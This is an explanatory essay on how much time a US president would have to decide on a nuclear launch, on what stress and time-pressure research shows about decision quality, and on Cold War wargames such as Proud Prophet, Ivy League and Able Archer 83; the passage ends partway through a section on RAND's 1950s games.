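# What wargames show about crisis decisions made in minutes

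## The minutes available and the claim about decision quality

In a wargame, people make decisions in a simulated conflict and face the consequences of one another's moves. Governments and researchers use wargames to study crises that have few historical examples, especially nuclear ones. A head of state who learns of an incoming nuclear attack may have only minutes to respond. Military planners and critics of artificial intelligence (AI) in the armed forces often say that leaders decide badly when they have so little time, and cite wargames as evidence. Testing this claim requires knowing how many minutes a leader would have, what has to happen in that time, and what counts as deciding badly.

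In the United States, the usual example, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024). The people and systems that warn of an attack and carry launch orders are called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Some estimates in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) count 250 systems. NC3 makes it possible to fire nuclear missiles after warning of an incoming strike and before it lands, which planners call launch under attack. The option exists mainly because land-based missiles sit in silos and cannot be moved out of the way.

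### From launch to order

In *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019), Bruce Blair, an expert on US nuclear command, worked out a schedule for one scenario, a Russian missile attack on the United States. He counted from the moment of launch.

| Minutes after launch | What happens |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | A satellite detects the missile's heat plume |
| 4 | Warning teams report how confident they are that this is an attack |
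| 4–9 | The president gets the news; advisers join a call |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command briefs the president on the threat and the options |
| 10–15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in flight and warning teams confirm the attack |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates |
| 17–17.5 | The president states a choice and proves their identity |
| 18–20 | The Pentagon war room writes and sends the order |
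| 20–22 | Crews check the order and unlock the missiles |
| 22–27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27–30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35–40 | US submarines begin to launch |

Detection is the quickest step. Satellites pick up the rocket engines with infrared sensors and send the data straight to the warning centers. Chinese satellites apparently work at a similar pace. The Washington Times (2025) reported a Pentagon finding that they can spot a long-range missile within 90 seconds and alert a command center in three to four minutes.

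Assessment is harder, because a heat plume shows only that something large has taken off. Ground radars provide a second check, but they have a range of about 3,000 miles and detect the missiles only about ten minutes into the flight, as Knight-Boyle (2025) explains in *All the King's Weapons*. They are useful because they work on a different physical principle from the satellites, so the same fault is less likely to affect both. A president in a hurry could order a launch before the radars had provided any data.

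Accounts differ on how the president gets the news. Blair thought the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, might call the president's cell phone. General Robert Kehler, who once held that post, described a more formal process to Knight-Boyle, in which increasingly senior people join a call until, if necessary, the president joins too. In a massive surprise attack, the officers in charge would probably bring in the president at once. Some advisers may never join the call, which Blair noted sometimes happens in both exercises and real events.

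The president can then choose from a book of prepared strikes, which a military aide who is always nearby carries in a satchel. After Jimmy Carter complained that the book was too dense for a fast decision, planners cut it down to what a former aide likened to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Planners can put together a small new strike during a crisis, but not one that needs hundreds of weapons. The president may also do nothing and wait for the attack to land.

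Once the president has chosen, the Pentagon can send the order, which is about 150 characters long, within a minute. Land-based missiles can fire two minutes after crews receive it, submarines need about 15, and nobody can recall a missile after launch.

### How many minutes are left

Let F be the flight time of the incoming missile, D the time it takes to detect it, A the time to assess the warning, C the time to reach the president and confer, and E the time to execute an order. The time T left for making up one's mind is then

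T = F − D − A − C − E

With Blair's figures and the earliest impact time, F is 27 minutes. Detection takes 1 minute, assessment 3, and the calls and briefing 6. Another 10 minutes pass between the president's choice and the launch of the last silo missile. That leaves the president T = 27 − 1 − 3 − 6 − 10 = 7 minutes to choose.

The decision window, a slightly different quantity, is the time between a leader's learning of a threat and the last moment at which a given response is still possible. It includes the part of the conference the president attends. On Blair's schedule, the president hears of the attack between minutes 4 and 9 and must choose by minute 17, so the window is 8 to 13 minutes. Time compression is the shrinking of that window by faster weapons, later warning or faster opponents. Automation might shorten or lengthen the window, depending on which step it speeds up.

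Published estimates of the president's share of the time range widely. The Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts put it at less than 10 minutes. Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control scholar, has published figures at both ends of the range. *Reframing the Nuclear De-alerting Debate*, which he wrote with Brown, gives "at most twelve minutes", while his *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?* gives "at best 2-3 minutes". Different assumptions about the decision could explain the gap without any disagreement about hardware. If the count starts only when the radars have confirmed the attack, at minute 15 at the latest, Blair's schedule leaves 2 minutes. If the president accepts that only the first few silo missiles will get away, the time available rises toward 12 minutes.

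The figures are also less independent than they look. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) took its execution times from Blair, and Knight-Boyle also relies on him. Brown and Lewis took their twelve minutes from a commission of Global Zero, the disarmament group that published Blair's schedule. Better estimates exist, but they are classified. A Strategic Command instruction, which Hayes (2026) examined in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, requires the armed services to estimate how likely crews are to receive a valid order and complete every step within a set time limit.

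For a missile launched from a submarine near the US coast, the time left to decide may be negative. The Congressional Research Service estimates its flight time at about half the 30 minutes a missile from Russian territory needs. With F at 15 and everything else as before, T is minus 5, so the warheads arrive before the last silo missile launches, even if the president takes no time to decide. Under more hopeful assumptions, the president joins the call at minute 4, the briefing takes one minute, and the first missiles leave three minutes after the order. Then T = 15 − 1 − 3 − 1 − 3 = 7 minutes again, but this applies only to the first missiles launched, and radar confirmation does not come until well into the deliberation.

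Submarine missiles could in principle arrive even sooner by flying a lower, flatter path than usual. In *Depressed trajectory SLBMs*, Gronlund and Wright (1992) calculated that their flight times could be comparable to the time it takes to launch a land-based missile, which would leave no time for deliberation. The missiles of the day could have hit bomber bases this way at ranges up to about 2,000 kilometers, but attacking hardened targets would have required a maneuvering warhead that neither side's missiles carried. The CIA's *Depressed Trajectories* (1982) called such attacks an unlikely role for Soviet submarine missiles. Blair expected stealthy cruise missiles fired from submarines offshore to escape detection all the way to their targets, which would leave no time to decide anything before they hit.

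These calculations apply only to launching silo missiles before they are destroyed. Other responses allow much more time. In Blair's account, American submarines start to fire at minute 35 or later, after the first Russian warheads have landed, and submarines on patrol are very hard to find. The death of the president and any successors, or the loss of the links that carry orders, could cut that time short. According to the Department of Defense's *Report on the Nuclear Employment Strategy of the United States* (2024), the country keeps the ability to launch under attack but "does not depend on" it, and planners are to keep reducing any pressure to use it.

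Critics doubt that a president on the phone at minute 10 would feel free to wait. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War?*, they see giving one person a few minutes to decide as the most likely source of miscalculation, while defenders answer that the forces can survive an attack and nothing obliges the president to launch. That is a good answer to whether the president must meet the deadline, but it leaves open how well a president would think under a deadline that he or she believed in. The guidance may also be shifting. Klippenstein (2026), in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button*, published testimony by the Pentagon official Elbridge Colby that the department is increasing the president's nuclear options. Having more options may make it easier to suit the response to the crisis, but comparing them also takes longer.

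### What a good decision is

Decision quality can be judged by process or by result. A good process is one in which the leader asked for missing information, weighed more than one option, and considered the possibility of being wrong. Results include errors or a wider war that nobody wanted.

The quality of a decision's outcome can differ from the quality of the process behind it. A president might hear that missiles are on the way, say the Russians would never do that, and hang up. If the alarm was false, the outcome is the best possible, even though the process was dreadful. Another president might question every adviser, use every available minute, and then launch because the sensor data were wrong.

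This is a problem for anyone who scores a game by its results. If the scenario contains a false alarm, a player who hangs up without ordering a strike gets full marks. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers, Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study that Congress ordered, distinguishes between striking on a mistaken picture of events and failing to act in time when a strike would have helped. If a game contains only false alarms, its results can't show whether a player was cautious or inattentive. Scoring the process avoids that problem, but someone then has to decide which habits of deliberation count as good, and a leader who skips a step may have a sound reason to.

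### What a short window takes away

Chambers and colleagues call a window of hours or a few days "constrained" and one of minutes "highly constrained". They expect more miscalculation in a highly constrained window because there is less time to gather information, develop options and consult, and the chance to act may soon pass. It helps to consider these pressures separately, because only one of them involves a failure of thinking.

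A president with fewer minutes to decide has less information, which can change the decision. As an invented example, suppose the odds of a real attack are 1 to 1,000 before any alarm, and a satellite signal is 100 times likelier if an attack is under way than if not. After the signal, the odds are 1 to 10, or about a 9 percent chance of attack. If radars then independently report an attack, and their report is equally strong evidence, the odds become 10 to 1, or about 91 percent. A president who has to choose at minute 9, before the radar report, and one who can choose at minute 15, after it, may reason equally well and still reach opposite conclusions. Even a longer flight would not reveal whether a warhead is nuclear or conventional, because early warning systems cannot tell the two apart, as Knight-Boyle points out.

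**There is less time to think.** In this case the leader has the facts but fails to use them properly, for example by settling on the first option, forgetting to ask an obvious question or misreading a briefing. Psychologists have studied extensively how time pressure affects judgment. People generally mean this kind of failure when they say that leaders decide badly in minutes.

**A leader who waits may lose the chance to act.** A silo missile that has not been launched by the time the incoming warheads land is destroyed. This gives even a president who reasons flawlessly an incentive to launch early, and he or she might do so on evidence that would not be enough if the launch could wait.

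The distinction matters because each problem has a different remedy. Better sensors and earlier warning provide information sooner. Some warning can come before any missile is launched. The Nautilus Institute's *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* quotes a military definition of strategic warning as notice that may come minutes, hours, days or longer before hostilities. Training and simpler briefings help people think faster. Forces and communications that can survive an attack remove the penalty for waiting. Chambers and colleagues recommend measures of all three kinds, and advise against giving up the option of prompt launch. If a game shows players launching too readily, the right remedy depends on which of the three problems caused it, but a game that only shortens the time available will often change all three at once.

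### Games, exercises and experiments

Some of the events behind the claim about short windows are wargames only in a loose sense. Chambers and colleagues held two tabletop exercises to see how far each of their proposals would help in a plausible crisis. A tabletop exercise is a guided discussion of a scenario, usually without an opponent who moves freely. It is a good way to find problems that planners have overlooked, but a poor way to measure anything, since participants only talk about what they would do and each group does so only once or twice.

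Drills provide another kind of evidence. On October 6, 1977, Carter became the first US president to take part in a simulated "Missile Attack Conference", a rehearsal of the call described above, according to the National Security Archive's *Ivory Item* (2024). The documents suggest that he probably authorized a mock retaliatory launch. The drill is unusually realistic evidence about presidents because a sitting president took part, but it was run only once, with no comparison group given more time, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs ordered the military to destroy the records.

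An experimental wargame is one that researchers run many times, changing one feature between groups to measure its effect. To study time, they would randomly assign players a short or a long clock and keep everything else the same. If the aim is to measure thinking, both groups must also receive the same information and have the same options still open at the end. Otherwise a difference between the groups might arise only because the fast group never saw a radar report. Experimental wargames are usually less realistic, because repeating a game dozens of times takes more players than there are former presidents and generals willing to take part.

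### Two versions of the claim

The weak form of the claim is that short windows worsen decisions somewhat. Chambers and colleagues hold roughly this view, saying only that a constrained window "might" increase the risk of miscalculation. They based it on documents, 33 interviews, a workshop and the two tabletop exercises, and they describe many of their conclusions as subjective.

The strong form of the claim is that decision quality collapses when the time available falls below some threshold. Ronald Reagan believed something like it. In a passage of his memoirs that Knight-Boyle quotes, he wrote that a president would have six minutes to respond to a blip on a radar scope and asked, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?" *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis 2007) reproduces Blair's version, that the procedure amounts to "going to war by checklist", with so much of it scripted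 that little deciding takes place.

Evidence for the weak claim would come from comparing players who face the same scenario with the same information but have different amounts of time. Those with less time should search less, weigh fewer options or make more errors on average, across enough games to rule out luck. A game in which everyone has the same few minutes cannot provide this evidence, even if it ends badly, because the players might have done just as badly with an hour.

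Testing the strong claim takes more than two groups, because two are not enough to find a threshold. Suppose players blunder in 20 percent of games when they have 30 minutes and in 40 percent when they have 5. The error rate may have risen steadily as time got shorter, or it may have stayed at 20 percent down to 7 minutes and then doubled. Only a series of time limits, some of them close together, could distinguish between these patterns. The distinction matters for policy because two extra minutes would help a little at any point if the rise is steady, but if there is a threshold, they could be extremely valuable near it and almost useless elsewhere.

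Researchers would also have to define beforehand what counts as a collapse in decision quality. One workable test is whether players still respond to the evidence, launching less often on a weak warning than on a strong one. Researchers would have to vary players' preparation as well as the time limit, because Chambers and colleagues expect time pressure to do less harm to people who are well prepared and well supported. A threshold found among novices might differ by several minutes from the threshold for a president who had rehearsed the decision, or the president might have no threshold.

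## Simulations of the 1960s that varied the time to respond

Psychologists had reasons to expect that hurried people would decide badly even before anyone tested the idea in a simulated international crisis. *Crisis Management* (Shapiro and Gilbert, 1975) gathered those reasons for the Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency, which funded the work through the Office of Naval Research. It condensed more than 100 studies of stress and decision-making into 81 propositions about how individuals and groups behave in a crisis.

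### Why hurry should do harm

Under stress, people notice fewer things and miss differences between the things they do notice. They screen out news that conflicts with their expectations and fall back on responses they have used before. They also tolerate ambiguity less, so they settle on an answer before they have enough information.

People under stress also overestimated how much time had passed in two sets of laboratory experiments and a study of emergency medical services. In a hypothetical case, someone who overestimates by half would feel that a ten-minute deadline had arrived after 6 minutes and 40 seconds. Shapiro and Gilbert describe a vicious circle in which a short deadline causes stress and the stress makes the deadline feel even closer.

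A few experiments tested time pressure itself. When Usdansky and Chapman shortened the time for a word-choice task, their subjects made more of the mistaken associations that psychologists had found to distinguish people with schizophrenia from others. Mackworth and Mackworth kept the time the same but asked for five times as many decisions. The number of errors rose fifteenfold, so the error rate per decision roughly tripled.

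Other experiments suggest that some hurry helps. Pepinsky and colleagues gave groups different information about how much time remained. Groups under moderate pressure completed more operations than groups under low pressure, and productivity fell only when pressure became high, though the researchers did not grade the quality of the operations. Dubno found that groups did better when their instructions stressed speed over quality. These results fit a pattern that Shapiro and Gilbert saw throughout the research on stress, in which performance improves as stress rises from low to moderate, because a little stress motivates people, and declines beyond some threshold.

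The strong form of the claim about short decision windows also assumes a threshold. Shapiro and Gilbert listed finding it first among the important questions that research had left open. Until it is found, the curve can fit almost any result, because better decisions under a deadline can be attributed to moderate stress and worse ones to high stress. One study that Shapiro and Gilbert reviewed found that even mild stress impaired decisions, and they attributed the conflict with other findings partly to disagreement about what counts as mild.

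Shapiro and Gilbert did treat the weak form of the claim as established, which is that greater time pressure leads people to consider fewer options, decide earlier than they need to and choose wrongly more often. To count as established, a claim generally needed support from at least two studies with sound methods. It also had to meet a generous condition, which was that it came from research on real-world decisions or seemed "intuitively applicable" to them. In most of the laboratory tasks, people chose among options whose consequences they already knew. In one, students bet on playing cards while receiving electric shocks. Shapiro and Gilbert acknowledged that a national leader faces a different task, because the leader has to think of the options and estimate where each might lead.

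### Whether experience protects people

Some people expect experts to decide better than others under a short deadline. Someone who has met a situation many times may recognize it within seconds and remember what worked, without comparing options.

The political scientist Charles Hermann, in *International Crisis as a Situational Variable*, argued that everyone handles new events roughly this way, matching them on a few features to events they already know. The method works if the match is right, but policymakers who misclassify an event can get into serious trouble. An expert's quick insight and a panicked leader's bad analogy may therefore come from the same habit. The difference is whether the past cases resemble the present one. No American president has seen a nuclear attack on the country begin, while officers in a warning center have watched many missile tests and so have much more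 to compare an alarm with.

The studies in Shapiro and Gilbert's review suggest that experience is most useful when it closely matches the decision being made. Taylor ran a business simulation in which 79 players made a personnel decision. Of several measures of their experience, including age and the number of people they supervised, only the number of personnel decisions they had made before was associated with more accurate decisions. More general experience had a different benefit. Older players with more supervisory experience were less confident in their choices and more willing to change them when new information contradicted them.

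Practice at a specific task can also offset some of the pressure. In an experiment by Lanzetta and Roby, groups of three people directed interceptor planes to defend three targets. Groups facing 15 aircraft did worse than groups facing 10, but they improved as they repeated the task. If the same holds for presidents, rehearsing the launch decision should help them more than decades of political experience.

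### Hermann's definition of a crisis

Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens goals the decision-makers rank highly, surprises them, and leaves them little time before it changes so much that they face a different decision. The last of these three features is close to what this account calls the decision window. He treated each feature as a scale, and the extremes of the three scales combine into eight types of situation. He hypothesized that all three features together change how leaders decide substantially more than one or two of them do.

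Four of the eight types involve a high threat. They show what he expected time and surprise to do.

| Type | Time | Surprise? | Hypothesis | Hermann's example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crisis | Short | Yes | A few top officials decide with little information and lean on analogies | Korea, 1950; Cuba, 1962 |
| Reflexive | Short | No | Officials carry out an existing plan, faster than in a crisis | Berlin blockade, 1948 |
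| Innovative | Long | Yes | Officials search widely and are open to new ideas | Britain's notice that it would end aid to Greece, 1947 |
| Deliberative | Long | No | Agencies commit themselves to rival proposals and bargain | Soviet ultimatum on Berlin, 1961 |

Hermann also expected leaders to overreact or underreact more in a crisis than in other situations. Personal antagonisms would stay subdued because everyone would feel the need to agree in the end. Afterward, the leaders would remain anxious and work hard to win allies' support for their choice. He offered these as hypotheses for others to test, and the historical cases only illustrate them.

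A warning of nuclear attack could belong in two rows of the table. If it were unexpected, it would be a crisis for the president but closer to a reflexive situation for the military, whose planners have prepared for it for decades and written a book of strikes to choose from. The Berlin blockade shows how such preparation can work. General Lucius Clay had proposed an airlift by early April 1948, so when Soviet forces began to stop traffic on June 24, he could call for one to start the next day. Hermann thought that knowing they had already considered a problem could push officials toward an almost automatic response. This danger differs from panic, because a president and advisers working through a prepared procedure might seem calm while nobody asked whether the plan suited the facts. Blair's worry about going to war by checklist is much the same.

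Hermann's examples of short time are also far longer than a missile's flight. President Truman first met his advisers about Korea on a Sunday evening and committed ground troops early the following Friday. In the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy ordered a blockade a week after his first meeting on the crisis. Blair's schedule for a missile attack gives the president 8 to 13 minutes, so Truman had roughly 500 to 800 times as long. Hermann noted that the detection of a ballistic missile attack could leave even less time than his examples.

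### What changed in the simulation

Historical cases cannot easily isolate the effect of time pressure. The crises in Korea and Cuba were both threatening, surprising and urgent, so a historian who finds that leaders considered few options cannot tell which feature was responsible. *Simulation for Crisis Management* (Havron and Blanton, 1977) describes a similar difficulty with the US government's system for managing crises, in which so many parts interact continuously that it is often hard to tell which one caused a good or bad performance. It recommends simulation as a way to find out.

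Hermann used the Inter-Nation Simulation, which Bremer (1970) classed as a man-machine simulation in *National and International Systems*. In such simulations, people make the decisions and a model calculates some of the consequences. Players act as leaders of imaginary nations, send one another messages and hold conferences. Mandel (1977) pointed out in *Political Gaming and Foreign Policy Making during Crises* that the Inter-Nation Simulation is more structured and quantified than the political games that officials played. That makes it easier to change one feature of a situation and count what people do differently.

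Margaret Hermann, who worked with Charles Hermann on several of these studies, analyzed eleven runs of the simulation in which 163 Navy petty officers played national decision-makers. According to Shapiro and Gilbert's summary of her results, players showed more anxiety, fear, frustration, hostility and tension when the threat was more intense and the time shorter. The upset players also wrote more messages to other players and held more conferences to try to reduce the threat.

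Charles Hermann varied threat, time and surprise separately to measure their effects alone and in combination. Groups with less time considered more options, the opposite of what most of the literature predicted. They considered the most when time was short and the threat was high. Groups with more time seem to have spent it on other parts of the decision.

Time also mattered more when the threat was greater. With invented numbers, groups facing a mild threat might list four options whatever their deadline, while groups facing a severe one might list five with plenty of time and seven with little. As one would expect, groups came up with more options when they had seen the situation coming. The combination of all three features had no statistically significant effect on the number of options. That counts somewhat against Hermann's idea that the full combination is special, although detecting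 a three-way effect takes much more data than detecting a simple one.

Shapiro and Gilbert noted that this partly contradicts their own proposition that severe crises reduce the number of options. The evidence for that proposition came from studies of particular crises, including Korea, and from broader reviews. I would give the simulation more weight as evidence about the effect of time, because Hermann could vary time separately from threat and surprise.

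Considering more options did not mean examining them more carefully. In Hermann's simulated crises, players glossed over important differences between options and drew only a few distinctions. Shapiro and Gilbert thought this might be a sensible way to save time, since sorting options into rough categories leaves fewer things to compare. A president could make the problem manageable by sorting the options into "launch now" and "wait", but "launch now" would then include both a strike on a few bases and one on hundreds of targets, and the difference between them could be millions of lives.

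Players in a simulated crisis also exchanged messages at a higher rate, perceived the rate as higher, and made decisions at a substantially higher rate. Players under pressure did more of almost everything the researchers counted, but these counts cover only parts of the decision process and don't show whether the players chose well. The hurried groups were better at considering more than one option, but they seem to have compared the options less carefully.

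Hermann hypothesized that personal antagonisms stay subdued, but Shapiro and Gilbert cite crisis studies and interviews with State Department officials as evidence that conflict within the deciding group increases. Some conflict can help. Torrance studied air crews in survival situations and found that disagreement about the task led to more accurate decisions, while disagreement driven by personal advancement interfered. But groups need time to benefit from an argument. When Frye and Stritch put groups under a short deadline, members mostly kept their initial positions. A conference call of a few minutes might therefore bring out a disagreement among the president's advisers without giving anyone time to be persuaded.

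### Counterattack or delay

*Counterattack or Delay* (Hermann, Hermann and Cantor, 1974) examined a decision much closer to launch under attack. It used an existing series of simulation runs in which players received warning of an imminent strategic attack on their nation from an unidentified source. The players could counterattack or delay retaliation.

This is a hard choice even for someone who thinks clearly. Striking immediately lets a nation use all its weapons but risks hitting the wrong country, while waiting may reveal who attacked but may also lose some of the weapons. Suppose the nation has a probability p of guessing the attacker correctly, a share s of its weapons would survive, and the attacker's identity would become clear after the attack. If all that matters is how much force lands on the real attacker, striking at once delivers an average share p of the nation's weapons and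 waiting delivers s, so waiting is better if s is larger than p. With three equally likely suspects, the nation should wait if more than a third of its weapons would survive. Any concern about destroying an innocent country strengthens the case for waiting. The result doesn't depend on how long the leader has to think, but the leader needs some time to work it out.

Hermann and colleagues looked at a broad range of variables and found seven that seemed important in determining which choice a nation made:

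- whether it had a system to help its weapons survive an attack
- its economic capabilities
- its military forces
- how much tension the decision-makers perceived in the world
- how ambiguous they thought the situation was
- their style of making decisions
- their self-esteem

They concluded that keeping deterrence stable in an extreme crisis takes more than invulnerable weapons. The factors they list relate to the three pressures that a short window creates. A survivability system reduces the penalty for waiting, perceived ambiguity concerns information, and decision style concerns how people think. Self-esteem varies from leader to leader, so two leaders with the same weapons and the same warning might do opposite things.

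Response time is not among the seven, so the paper is not evidence that shorter deadlines make leaders launch. It also does not show that time was unimportant, because time could not have distinguished the groups if they all had about the same amount.

The seven variables should also be treated with some caution. Researchers who reanalyze old data and test many variables will find some that seem to matter by chance. If 40 irrelevant variables were tested at the usual 5 percent standard for statistical significance, about two would pass. Some of the variables are also hard to interpret as causes. Researchers can give one nation a survivability system and withhold it from another, but players form their own view of world tension as the game goes on. Seeing more tension might incline a group to strike, or a group already inclined to strike might see more tension.

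### From petty officers to presidents

A petty officer playing the leader of an imaginary country is very different from a head of government, but the lack of experience may matter less than it seems to. If experience helps mainly with decisions of the same kind, as Taylor's results suggest, then neither a petty officer nor a president has much relevant experience for a nuclear attack. Mandel found some support for using inexperienced players when he ran games with students at Yale, modeled on a CIA game about a dispute between China and Vietnam over islands. The expert and non-expert players produced similar results. However, neither group had to decide about nuclear weapons in minutes, and the government staff in the CIA's games were mostly analysts, who are not heads of government either.

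Personality is a bigger obstacle. If decision style and self-esteem affect whether people strike back, as Hermann and colleagues found, the proportion of petty officers who do so is a poor guide to what presidents would do. People who seek and win the presidency probably differ from sailors in both traits, and since only one person is president at a time, that person's traits matter more than the average.

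Hermann expected leaders in a crisis to rely on analogies with past events and on their existing beliefs about whether the other side was friendly or hostile. But players who have just taken over an imaginary country have few memories of its rivals, while a real president facing a warning about Russia has decades of history to draw on, some of it misleading. The simulation may therefore understate how much a hurried leader would rely on the past.

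The simulation also leaves out most of a government. Havron and Blanton describe how information in a US crisis goes directly to major watch centers and the White House Situation Room, without the usual summarizing at intermediate levels. They also warn that agencies may cling to routines or compete with one another. A small team of players has fewer of these problems. When a decision must be made in minutes, they would mainly slow the assessment of the warning and the effort to reach the president.

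Stress is harder to judge, because the petty officers were anxious and afraid but knew that nobody would die. Their stress may have been moderate, in the range where people work harder and communicate more, while a president who believed that warheads were minutes away might be well past that range. Moderate stress would explain why the simulated leaders became so active under pressure, but nobody can check this explanation without knowing where that range ends.

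The finding that less time produces more options cannot hold for every deadline, because a group with no time cannot come up with any. If it holds over some range, the relationship must reverse at some shorter deadline. Comparing a short time with a long one cannot show where. A president in a missile attack would not have to invent options, because the book of prepared strikes contains them. The president would need time to ask how they differ, which Hermann's players did poorly.

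## Cold War games played by officials

Hermann's players were sailors, but senior American officials also played wargames. Several of those games ended in simulated nuclear war, and people who warn about hasty decisions often cite them. In any such game, it matters both how long a move takes in the story and how long the players get to decide on it. A team might spend an afternoon on a choice that a president would have to make in ten minutes, or spend ten minutes on a month of diplomacy.

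### Proud Prophet

The best known of these games is Proud Prophet, which the Pentagon ran in 1983. The economist Thomas Schelling supplied the idea, and Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger agreed to use the game to test existing war plans under stress. Several hundred people from the armed forces, the CIA and the State Department took part, according to *Chinese Nuclear Strategy*, a War Room article by a former Pentagon official. Weinberger and General John Vessey, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, secretly made the final decisions through stand-ins, because Weinberger thought the other players would behave differently if they knew. The fighting phase began on June 13 and took 12 days of round-the-clock play, spread over seven weeks.

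The war escalated in six steps:

1. The Soviets used a biological agent against Bonn, the West German capital. NATO needed four days to work out where it came from.
2. Soviet and allied armies attacked West Germany and used chemical weapons against NATO air bases.
3. When the front began to break, Weinberger ordered the use of low-yield nuclear artillery shells, and the Soviets replied in kind.
4. Both sides turned to larger nuclear weapons, which wrecked ports and bridges across Europe.
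5. Both sides used strategic nuclear weapons on military targets and damaged nearby cities as well.
6. Weinberger ordered a general nuclear attack.

The American players had assumed that the Soviets would accept a ceasefire after a limited nuclear strike, but the Soviet team responded with massive retaliation. Each side used a hotline to explain its actions, but neither trusted the other. About half a billion people died in the game's first exchanges.

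Most of this account comes from two participants, not the official record. Paul Bracken chronicled the game and later described it in a book. Phillip Karber, who helped create the game and stood in for Weinberger, gave an interview in 2022, almost 40 years afterward. The Pentagon has released the after-action report, but with heavy redactions that removed the findings and their implications for real policy. According to one surviving passage, signals that one side considers clear "are hard for the other side to understand, even in a game".

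The same caution applies to claims about what the game changed. In Bracken's account, Weinberger and Vessey discarded many strategic concepts as irresponsible or beyond American capabilities; *War Room* lists launch on warning and early nuclear use among them. Bracken also credits the game with moderating the Reagan administration's rhetoric about nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Ronald Reagan and Nuclear War* is more reserved, and notes that nobody knows whether Weinberger ever briefed Reagan on the game.

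Later events only partly fit Bracken's account. According to the National Security Archive, Reagan did not have a true option to launch under attack until later in the 1980s. Smaller nuclear strikes became available late in the decade because Weinberger himself insisted on them. He may have wanted to give a president more choices without expecting any to work well, but US war plans did not simply drop the ideas that had failed in the game.

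The events described in War Room unfolded over hours and days, and no decision had to be made while missiles were in flight, though War Room lists a lack of time to collect and analyze information among the game's lessons. The American side misjudged how the Soviets would respond to a limited strike, and another hour of thought would probably not have corrected that. The players were also following NATO doctrine, which went from direct defense through deliberate escalation to a general nuclear response. This is closer to what Hermann called a reflexive situation, in which officials carry out an existing plan, than to panic under a deadline.

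### Ivy League

Ivy League, which ran from March 1 to 5, 1982, came closer to the decision a president would face in a missile attack. Former Secretary of State William Rogers played the president, and Richard Helms, a former head of the CIA, played the vice president. The official scenario is still classified, but the Wall Street Journal published a leaked version a few weeks after the game. In that version, the Soviets attacked American forces in several regions, used chemical weapons and hit a US ship with a nuclear weapon. Rogers ordered the use of tactical nuclear weapons in response to the chemical attack. On the fourth day, a Soviet attack of 5,000 megatons struck the United States and killed the president in the White House. Helms, aboard the airborne command post, ordered a retaliatory strike under the main US nuclear war plan.

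If the leaked version is right, the stand-in president died before he could make the decision that most worries critics of short decision windows. The decision then passed to his deputy after the capital had been hit, so the game is weak evidence of how a president would respond to a warning alone.

Carlucci (1982), the deputy defense secretary, invited Reagan to watch the decision on March 4 from 6:45 to 7:15 in the evening. The exercise president's schedule for that day is among the CIA papers that Gates (1982) passed on to his superiors in *DDI Participation in NINE LIVES IV and IVY LEAGUE 82 Exercises*. It included two long briefings, two hours of meetings with ambassadors, lunch, and a final meeting in the Situation Room from six to seven. Half an hour is about the flight time of a missile from Russia, but the timetable does not show how many of those minutes Helms had. The senior players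 had also been prepared for the decision. The Department of Defense's *Exercise IVY LEAGUE* (1982) lists a seminar beforehand and a briefing on a smaller nuclear release, probably on the first evening. The earlier moves therefore took days, and only the last decision had a time limit anything like that of a real crisis.

John McMahon, the CIA's executive director, complained that nobody filtered the intelligence reports as the nuclear threat grew, and that the stand-in president "was inundated with information" that did not deserve his attention. The reports gave facts without interpretation. Communications with commanders became so overloaded that some messages never arrived.

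Too many reports would do far more harm when there is less time to decide. On Blair's schedule, a president has about seven minutes to choose a response. If each report took 30 seconds to read, 14 reports would take up all of that time.

In 1982, the president also had no small strike to order if the Soviets made a limited attack, and even an hour to think would not have changed that. The only US options ready for immediate use were huge strikes, apparently involving hundreds of weapons or more.

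Nine Lives, a linked exercise, tested whether possible successors to the president could govern from secret locations. One CIA participant found that about 30 people were trying to run a world war and a country. Shortly after a massive exchange of missiles, the people in the command post had three hours before both sides' bombers reached their targets, but they became absorbed in how to reconstitute Congress. The intelligence team answered cables instead of anticipating events, partly because of advice before the exercise to keep a separate support unit busy with requests.

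The Joint Chiefs wanted Ivy League to test plans and procedures, not the players' judgment. They called it a "no fault exercise" and did not second-guess the players' basic decisions.

### Able Archer and allied consultation

NATO rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons in exercises, including the WINTEX and Able Archer series. The National Security Archive published the scenario of Able Archer 83, in which "Blue" represented NATO and "Orange" its opponent. In the exercise, Blue's limited nuclear strike failed to stop Orange. NATO commanders then proposed a much larger "follow on use of nuclear weapons" and carried it out on the morning of November 11.

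The exercise had begun on November 7, so both rounds of nuclear use happened within five days. Each consultation therefore took at most five days, though the dates don't give its exact length. Blue was under time pressure because it was losing a land war and would lose more ground and troops by waiting, whereas a president who waits during a missile attack may lose the silo missiles within minutes. Allies add further delay, because several governments may have to confer before anyone can act.

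Able Archer's violent ending is weak evidence of how leaders would choose. According to after-action reports that the National Security Archive obtained, NATO's supreme commander decided before the exercise to reduce the level of nuclear exchange. If organizers can set the amount of nuclear use beforehand, that amount does not measure the players' restraint.

### Games in which players held back

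Other games of the period support the opposite conclusion. In the mid-1950s, two divisions of the RAND Corporation, a research organization funded by the US Air Force, built rival versions of a "Cold War Game". *Moral Choices Without Moral Language*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, compares them.

RAND's mathematicians wanted a game with rules strict enough to test strategies scientifically. Players managed 19 countries on a pegboard, trading five commodities, forming alliances and fighting wars. People made all the moves, although one designer, Olaf Helmer, compared a player to "an analogue computer". In one game, the United States and the Soviet Union began by dropping hydrogen bombs on each other, and a third player, who represented an imaginary Middle East, then occupied both. Another round covered about two years of game time and ended in atomic war.

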